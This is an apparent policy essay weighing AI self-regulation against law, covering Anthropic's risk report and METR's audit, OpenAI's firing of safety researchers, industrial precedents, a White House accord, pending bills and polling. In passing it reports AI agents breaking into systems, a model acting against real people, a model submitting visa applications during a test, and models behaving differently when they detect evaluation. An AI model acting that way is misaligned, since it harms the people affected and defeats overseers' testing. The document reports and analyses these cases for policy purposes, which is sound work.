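OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions concern that this weakened oversight while the company prepared to sell shares. The change could also have brought safety work closer to the people who train the models. OpenAI needed no one's permission to abolish the team, even though its published framework shared the team's name.

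### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic regularly publishes a report on how dangerous it considers its own models. In the August edition, it admitted that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are easier to trace than the public, so the danger was probably smaller than the 133 million figure suggests. But these filters are a large part of Anthropic's stated reason for releasing its models at all, and the company took eleven months to fix the gap.

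The public learned of the gap because Anthropic published it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all. A rule that punished companies for every mistake they disclosed would discourage further disclosure. Aviation regulators deal with this by going easier on airlines that promptly report their own mistakes, while still punishing concealment.

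The same report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The speed matters because AI that helps build its own successors could improve faster than people can check it, and Anthropic's framework sets a threshold for this. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, read the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

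In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but most readers would take it to mean that the company was comfortably below two, and the private text shows that it was unsure. People who assess their own work tend to round in their own favour, often without meaning to deceive. METR had already raised a related problem in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report, where it objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

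METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and not on what it had observed.

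METR's outside audit of Anthropic (a check by a body the company does not control) is an example of how self-regulation should work. Brinsa reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements and interviews with researchers. Anthropic deserves credit for that access. METR questioned the company's wording and published its doubts.

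But Anthropic controlled which evidence the public could see. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, and arguably a good one for safety, but the redactions leave everyone else trusting METR "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress should subpoena the full evidence. A regulator could also read it in confidence, as drug regulators do with trade secrets, which would keep it from rivals.

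Companies also choose the terms of each audit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. By November METR had better terms, including the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something.

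Companies can also reduce the access they give inspectors. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had excluded the UK's AISI from pre-release tests for the first time. Only weeks earlier, AISI had caught the model's predecessor acting against real people. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from the institute. They may have had good reasons, but an inspector that depends on companies for access has to worry about losing it.

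### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

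The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

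Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared. OpenAI has real secrets, including security details that would help a thief, and no company can let each employee decide alone which ones to pass on. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had also fired two researchers for alleged leaking in 2024, both of whom had worked on safety. Those firings could mean the company is strict about secrets or that it is hard on safety staff.

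The case is a problem for self-regulation even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three researchers. An outside evaluator needs employees to tell it where to look, and here the company under investigation decided which conversations with the evaluator were grounds for dismissal. Other employees may now say less to METR. The researchers wrote that they feared communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

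Legal protection for people who report safety problems could help here without the government taking over inspections. Federal law protects American nuclear workers who report safety problems to the regulator. California's AI law protects some employees who warn the authorities or their own managers about catastrophic risks, but its list of people they can warn does not include private evaluators such as METR.

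### Chemicals and nuclear power

Older industries have much longer records of self-regulation. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies feared a wave of new laws. Their trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental rules that every member had to adopt. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether it worked, using data on about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

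Members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution no faster than other companies, and probably more slowly. The programme had no outside inspectors in those years and no real penalties. King and Lenox concluded that companies could benefit from its reputation without doing what it required. Members were larger and polluted more to begin with, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), who adjusted for such differences and used later data, found that members' plants released about 16% more toxic pollution than similar plants outside the programme.

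The programme does seem to have reduced accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that it made accidents at members' plants about two-thirds less likely. The theory may explain why, since an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, kill its workers and get on the news, while emissions slowly harm neighbours who may never know the cause.

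If this carries over to AI, companies will probably be better at stopping their own agents from breaking into other companies, which publicly embarrasses them, than at preventing misuse that nobody may ever trace to them. Gates is mainly worried about misuse, so the evidence supports him more than the average of the two studies would suggest. The evidence also supports requiring records, because a company that knows investigators could trace an attack to its model bears more of the harm.

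Nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and give it a grade. The public doesn't see the grades, but chief executives compare them in private, and a bad one can raise a plant's insurance costs. Rees (1994) called his book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one company could ruin all of them. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s.

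INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years. The two also depended on each other, as they did at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner did little until 1987, when the commission found that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the owner to replace its management, and top executives left.

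AI companies would find INPO hard to copy. Most utilities in the 1980s had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer from another company could look at everything without helping that company take customers. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's readers for fear of helping competitors, so it is very unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers inspect its laboratories. AI companies would probably have to use inspectors from outside the industry, who are less likely to know where the problems are.

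### Medicines, planes and cars

Gates correctly pointed out on CNN, as TMZ reported, that the law regulates cars, planes and medicines. But manufacturers still do most of the testing in each of these industries, so the comparison is a stronger argument for legal duties and outside checks than against companies checking themselves.

Medicines are Gates's best example. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against infections, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company had tested the mixture's taste, smell and appearance but not its safety, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

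The next year, Congress passed a law requiring companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe and then wait, normally 60 days, during which the agency could refuse the drug. Trump's June order also gives the government time with a new AI model, but no power to refuse it. The FDA's power to refuse drugs mattered in 1960 and 1961, when an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the maker of thalidomide for better evidence. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, while in other countries thousands of babies were born with severe deformities.

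Review can also do harm. After thalidomide, Congress also required proof that a drug works, and Peltzman (1973) estimated that the requirement cut the number of new drugs by more than half, with little benefit to patients. Economists still argue about his figures, but delaying a drug can kill people who need it. Any AI review should therefore be quick and cover only models that could do very serious harm.

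Planes fit Gates's argument less well. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX. A fault in a single sensor could cause the plane's new software to push its nose down. This led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that the agency had delegated too much. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure in their certification work.

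Boeing had legal duties, detailed standards and a regulator with the power to ground its planes. Officials still missed the danger because they depended on the company for facts they did not check. A new AI agency would begin with far less expertise than the FAA, so it could easily end up in the same position. But delegation did not make flying dangerous in general. American airlines went from early 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. Congress responded to the Boeing case by giving the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

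With cars, American law relies on the companies even more. Carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and the government does not approve models before they go on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars, tests them, and can order a recall. Kahane (2015), a statistician at the agency, estimated that seat belts, airbags and other safety technology saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. Not all of those lives can be attributed to the rules, because carmakers introduced some of these features before the law required them, but the record does show that self-checking and law can work together.

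However, independent tests have to resemble real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software detected when a test was under way. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between test and road emissions in 2014 by measuring the exhaust on the road. AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody designed them to cheat, so an AI regulator could not rely on the company's own results either.

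The carmakers' system works because a recall usually comes in time. When a defective brake kills some people, the agency notices and the company repairs the rest of the cars. A similar system could work for AI fraud or bad medical advice, but not for a model that helps someone make a pathogen or one whose weights anyone can download, because a recall would come too late. For those models, the 1938 drug law is the better precedent. The company would run and pay for the tests, and an official who had seen the evidence could block the model's release.

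## The Trump administration's answer and the voluntary accord

The Trump administration disagrees with Gates about both the danger and the remedy. Trump calls the fear of catastrophe a hoax, and he and other opponents of new rules argue that restrictions would give China the upper hand in AI. The two claims are independent. A senator who believes that AI might help a terrorist start a pandemic could still vote against a licensing law because Chinese companies would ignore it.

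### The claim that the danger is a hoax

On 14 September Trump rejected new guardrails and called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" (Hill, 2026, *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’*). Two weeks later he blamed the Democrats and told reporters that "they would love to see it shut down", and that global warming had been the same sort of hoax (Leeman, 2026, *Trump Says Bill Gates Loves AI*).

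This claim about motives doesn't fit the people giving the warnings. Many of them ran AI companies and would lose a fortune in a shutdown. One of them, Musk, spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024.

Trump's AI adviser David Sacks made a better version of the argument in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't, so the motive is plausible. But that motive can't explain why a British government body recorded Anthropic's model attacking real people, or why Gates, who no longer runs a company, is worried.

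In practice, Trump has not treated the danger as imaginary. His June order on testing acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", according to Fortune (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, he had put off signing a similar order because he feared it would weaken America's technological edge. A commentary from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, quotes him as saying that the earlier version "could've been a blocker". Its author preferred the weaker June order but objected to the thinking behind both.

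Trump also accepts that some people will misuse AI. "I believe we are going to nab them," he said on 29 September, naming the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do it (Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* has the fuller quotation). That may be enough for fraud, but it is a poor plan for an engineered virus, because an arrest after the release doesn't stop the epidemic. To trace a user, the FBI would also need the records that Gates wants the law to require.

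### What safety rules would cost

The argument about China is more serious. American companies are some months ahead of Chinese ones. American rules would slow only the American companies, so the lead would shrink and could disappear. Gates replied on NBC that safeguards would not dramatically hinder the industry, but he gave no figures.

How much a rule would shorten the American lead depends a good deal on the kind of rule. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both countries otherwise advance at the same speed. A rule that delayed every American release by 30 days would shorten that lead by at most one month, and only in the models customers can use, because a company could keep training its next model while officials tested the last one.

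A permanent slowdown is worse. Suppose monitoring all their research took all American companies the extra 20% in computing power that OpenAI estimated for its own monitoring, and their progress slowed in proportion. They would make ten months' progress in a year and lose a six-month lead in three years.

The actual burden would probably be lighter than this, since companies need to monitor only part of their research and progress depends on more than computing power. More importantly, OpenAI accepted the burden without a law. Requiring the same of every company would add very little for OpenAI and would mostly affect companies that now do less.

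The administration's position is awkward, because if the companies are policing themselves as well as Trump says, a law requiring them to do so would not slow them much. Its best reply is that a company can drop a useless test within a week, while Congress might take years to repeal a law requiring it. The concern is reasonable, since American drug review, by one estimate, deprived patients of many new medicines.

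Gates is probably right about the narrow rules he wants for dangerous biology, which would affect few models. His case for a tax on AI tokens is weaker. The tax would make every use of AI more expensive, and it is partly meant to slow the replacement of workers.

### China's own rules and the talks with Beijing

China already requires a form of review before release. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company generally has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. A technical standard from 2024 also sets the kind of pass mark that Gates finds missing from the White House scheme. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer.

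Chinese developers have stayed within months of the Americans under these rules, and with fewer advanced chips, so compulsory review doesn't in itself stop a country from competing. But the comparison is limited. The Chinese rules are mostly about politically sensitive content, which a company can test for more cheaply than help with making a virus. They also cover services offered to the public in China, but mostly not model weights that foreigners download. Chinese companies might be even closer to the Americans without the rules.

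An American law would not reach those downloadable models, but the administration can't solve that problem by winning the race either. If an American model can help someone make a pathogen today, and a Chinese model that anyone can download will match it in a few months, being ahead gives the United States those months to prepare but no lasting protection.

That is a good reason to talk to China, and the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI after Xi Jinping's visit in September. If both imposed similar limits on AI help with biological weapons, neither would be at a disadvantage. Earlier talks are a reason to keep expectations modest, though. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI and issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a useful promise that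 required little of either side.

### Trump's remarks about Gates

NBC's Yamiche Alcindor asked Trump about Gates at the White House on 29 September, two days after the *Meet the Press* broadcast. According to Leeman, she raised the possibility of hundreds of millions of deaths. "Now he's not saying that anymore," Trump said. Alcindor pointed out that Gates had said it on Sunday. Trump answered that he didn't care about Sunday, because "yesterday he didn't say that at all" and "went the opposite". He added that Gates was only "one voice".

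"Yesterday" was Monday, 28 September. Trump did not say where or to whom Gates had spoken, and no statement by Gates from that day matching his description has become public. On the day Trump spoke, The New York Times published Gates's conversation with Ezra Klein, which contained much the same warning. Gates may have recorded it earlier, so it doesn't prove what he said on Monday. But he was still stressing the danger on CNN in October, which strongly suggests he had not changed his mind.

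Perhaps Gates said something more optimistic in private, or someone gave Trump an inaccurate account. Gates does expect great benefits from AI, and a hurried listener could mistake that for backing down. As of October, Gates was still hoping to meet with Trump, and no meeting between them on AI had become public by early December. Gates does not seem to have answered Trump's remark directly.

### What the companies signed

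Trump made these remarks after he and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, met more than a dozen technology executives at the White House. When Semafor asked him about AI safety, he said that "there should be tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). That evening he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him calling the accord "almost like a constitution".

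Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had begun thinking about such a pact only the week before, at the state dinner for Xi. Zuckerberg then drafted it, according to Stan (2026) in *Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. People may be more likely to keep promises they wrote themselves, but they are unlikely to include a penalty for breaking them.

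Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI while Sam Altman was speaking at the company's developer conference. Trump also signed. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive was among those who had called for slower development.

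The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. This includes risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems or otherwise get access in unintended ways.
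- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The accord is better than a vague promise to be careful. It covers training as well as released models, which OpenAI's own governance framework mostly does not. Having an outside auditor as well as an internal team is also sensible, since OpenAI's staff missed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

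The weak point of the four layers is that the auditor's findings go to the board of the company that hired the auditor. A board committee can be independent of the managers, but Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors. The six companies also don't promise to show each other their audits, so a company that suspects a rival of cutting corners learns nothing new and has as much reason as before to do the same.

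### What happens if a company breaks its promise

Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, but the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the one sentence about future regulation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

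A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about what it does, though Duball points out that Trump left it off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors. A large developer that copied the accord's promises into its published safety framework would make them binding under California's AI law. People who think a company has harmed them can also sue. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack under a California law against computer intrusion. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that OpenAI can't escape liability by saying the agents acted on their own.

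The accord answers some of Gates's concerns about companies' internal checks, but hardly any of his demands on governments.

| What Gates wants | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| A legal duty to have safeguards | A voluntary promise, with a law possible later |
| Compulsory review of models that could help design a disease | An audit of the company's controls, with no power to stop a release |
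| Records of use, and a part for law enforcement | Monitoring by the company, with no stated duty to keep records for investigators |
| A clear threshold and a consequence for crossing it | Standards for the companies to work out together |
| International rules on bioterrorism | Promises by six American companies |

People who attended the signing disagreed about how far it went. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start, and Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks "is still under discussion". Sacks sounded more satisfied, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

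Outsiders disagreed too. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, considered the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left open questions about governing frontier AI. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies could reduce the harm.

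### The order about the name

On the day of the accord, which deals with safety and isn't binding, Trump also signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order deals only with vocabulary, and the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that it doesn't change the legal definition of AI. Trump asked Congress to put the new term into law.

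The administration's new name, "super intelligence", is unfortunate because it covers even an ordinary chatbot, which is not what Jacob Coxon meant when he accused companies of racing towards superintelligence. A reader could easily think the accord is about machines that outgrow human control, when most of it is about checks a company could have run years ago.

### From the task force to the first deadlines

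At the signing, Trump suggested a committee of about ten people, possibly chosen from the executives in the room, to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of government officials, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of the vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump put in charge of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, so the commission may still have a role even though it was missing from Trump's list. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the group's task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Those divisions may explain some of the mixed signals from the White House.

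The task force acted quickly when an AI model caused a problem for the government itself. Its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

On 15 October the task force adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to assess the risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Gates has little reason to object to the list, which includes his gravest concern. He might object to the council, because Trump appointed Zuckerberg and Huang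 to it in March, and both have signed the accord that the council's report could find inadequate.

The centre that tests AI models for the Commerce Department is supposed to be independent, but officials there were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This could give the testers more influence, but it could also make it harder for them to publish a result that embarrasses a president who has called the danger a hoax.

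Trump's tone softened a little in November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). The two statements are compatible if he means voluntary guardrails, whereas Gates wants mandatory ones.

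The accord set no dates. The White House announced some on 3 December, when the task force met the six companies, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

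These dates are an improvement, because outsiders can now ask a company in January who its auditor is. But the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish. The order is also odd, because companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need any standards for the auditor to check. At best, the auditor will help write strict standards, and at worst, the company will write standards it already meets and the auditor will confirm this.

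It may also be hard to find six good auditors in four weeks. Many of the people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a virus or would hide what it is doing work for the companies, and few work elsewhere. METR's reviews of Anthropic took months. A company could still meet the deadline by hiring an accounting firm on 30 December and giving it a checklist.

### Bills that would make duties binding

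California, New York and Illinois have already passed binding laws on frontier AI, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The administration wants to remove many state rules. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state regulation of AI, and that the White House proposed a single national standard in March 2026. A federal law could therefore leave the companies with fewer duties than they have now, depending on what it contained and which state laws it overrode.

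Several bills in Congress would add duties. The closest to Gates's proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced models would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme, and a company that released a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Like Trump's voluntary testing scheme, the bill doesn't set a score that a model has to reach. The department would later propose permanent rules to Congress.

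Hawley also introduced the AI LEAD Act with the Democrat Dick Durbin. It would let people sue the developer of a harmful AI system much as they can sue the maker of a defective product. The bill would mainly help victims of smaller harms. The Republican Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers to the authorities.

In 2026, the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen both orders and customers. The bill hardly mentions chatbots, but it might do as much against Gates's worst case. It would not slow American AI developers, so the argument about China doesn't apply to it.

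All four bills have sponsors or supporters in both parties, but Congress was still deadlocked over AI when the companies signed the accord. Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force, and that consensus was "elusive". Gates would presumably say that fast change makes a law more urgent. But Johnson is right that detailed rules can become outdated, so Congress would do better to set the duty and let an agency update the tests.

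The Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer, described strong AI legislation as much more likely than before. Passing it will take time, because bills that have not passed die with the old Congress on 3 January and have to be reintroduced, and one of the sponsors, Durbin, is retiring. Trump can also veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, which would require many Republican votes.

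Congress could get around this by attaching AI rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. Trump did veto it in 2020, but Congress overrode him. The law firm WilmerHale also expects the new majorities to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which don't need his signature. A committee could question the six companies under oath about what their auditors found.

A bargain is also possible. Trump needs Congress to replace the state laws with the single national standard he wants. Democrats could support one in return for requirements for every developer, including mandatory testing of the few models that might help make a biological weapon. The companies might accept, since one federal rule is easier to follow than three or more state ones and would apply equally to their American rivals. The deal would depend largely on whether Trump saw such a law as guardrails or as "robust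 regulation".

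## Who agrees that self-regulation is not enough

Gates said that "no one" thinks self-regulation is enough. Trump has praised self-regulation, so the remark isn't literally true, but it could still be roughly true of the American public or of the people who build AI. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times since late 2025, and most company leaders have stated their views in public.

### What Americans told AP-NORC

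The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. They published the results in October as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). NORC recruits its panel at random instead of taking volunteers, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Gates's interview aired on the fourth of the five polling days, and Trump signed the accord the day after polling ended, so neither can have affected the answers much.

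*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the speed is about right and 8% said it is too slow. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) think it is developing too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

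These results support Gates's case only indirectly. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may hope that the companies will slow down voluntarily, and "keeping AI under human control" could mean anything from a law to informal pressure from the White House.

### Polls about who should be in charge

Fox News came closer to testing Gates's claim in December 2025, when it asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported that 28% chose the tech industry itself, more than chose state governments (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%). About one in ten wanted no regulation at all. So nearly four in ten voters did not pick any part of government. Women and younger voters were more cautious about AI in general, but also more inclined to let the industry monitor itself.

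That poll was taken before the break-ins and warnings of 2026, and respondents could choose only one overseer. In May 2026, Fox asked how much responsibility each should have, and 54% said "a great deal" for the tech industry and 51% for the federal government (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The figures total more than 100%, so at least some voters want both. Many of the people who picked the industry in December may also have wanted a law for it to follow.

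Navigator Research, a left-leaning polling project, asked people to name up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 48% named independent experts from outside both government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency like the one that approves medicines, and 21% the AI companies. Gates exaggerated, but clearly only a minority would leave AI regulation to the companies.

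### How the wording changes the answer

Pollsters get quite different figures for the share of Americans who want more AI regulation, partly because they offer different answers. In February and March 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65% said too little and 26% said about right. In a poll published at the end of March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked only whether the government was doing enough, and 74% said no while 13% said yes. Quinnipiac did not offer "about right", an answer that people without a strong opinion can choose.

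By the summer Annenberg's figure was 68% (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans), a rise small enough to be due to chance. In October researchers at the University of Southern California asked 2,980 people a similar question, and 76% said the government was doing too little, including 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day (*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). September's warnings may have changed some minds, but the two universities use different panels, so the whole eight-point difference can't be assumed to be a change of opinion.

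In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the question included a reason for each answer. Of 5,154 adults, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The parties were close, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans choosing strict regulation. Rutgers surveyed volunteers from an online panel, which is less reliable than a random sample even after statistical adjustment.

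In June, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked likely voters about a proposal very close to Gates's. The Miami Herald reported that 68%, including 64% of Republicans, supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. The question as quoted there mentions no drawback, and support might well be lower if pollsters added that a review could delay a useful product by several months. Fox did include a drawback in December 2025, when it asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development.

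Allowing for all this, between six and eight in ten Americans probably want more AI regulation than there is now. That is a large majority for American politics, and it includes most Republicans.

### Slower development, rules and trust in government

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that most Americans want AI to slow down but not stop. People who want rules for AI don't necessarily trust the government to write them. Early in 2026, Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

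If 68% of people think the government regulates AI too little and 63% doubt that it can regulate AI properly, then at least roughly 31% think both. This is approximate because the figures come from different polls. The two views are consistent, since someone can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still want it to do more.

Distrust of politicians probably also explains some of the support for new regulatory bodies. According to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), 74% of voters in a Harvard poll wanted a "bipartisan government agency" to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" appeals to people who trust neither party, so a plain "government agency" might have received less support.

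Gates's international body has much less support than national rules. In Fox's May poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act alone. About six in ten Republicans opposed coordination. Most people also still want Congress to deal with other issues first. Navigator found in October that 21% put AI among their top five issues, three times as many as in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

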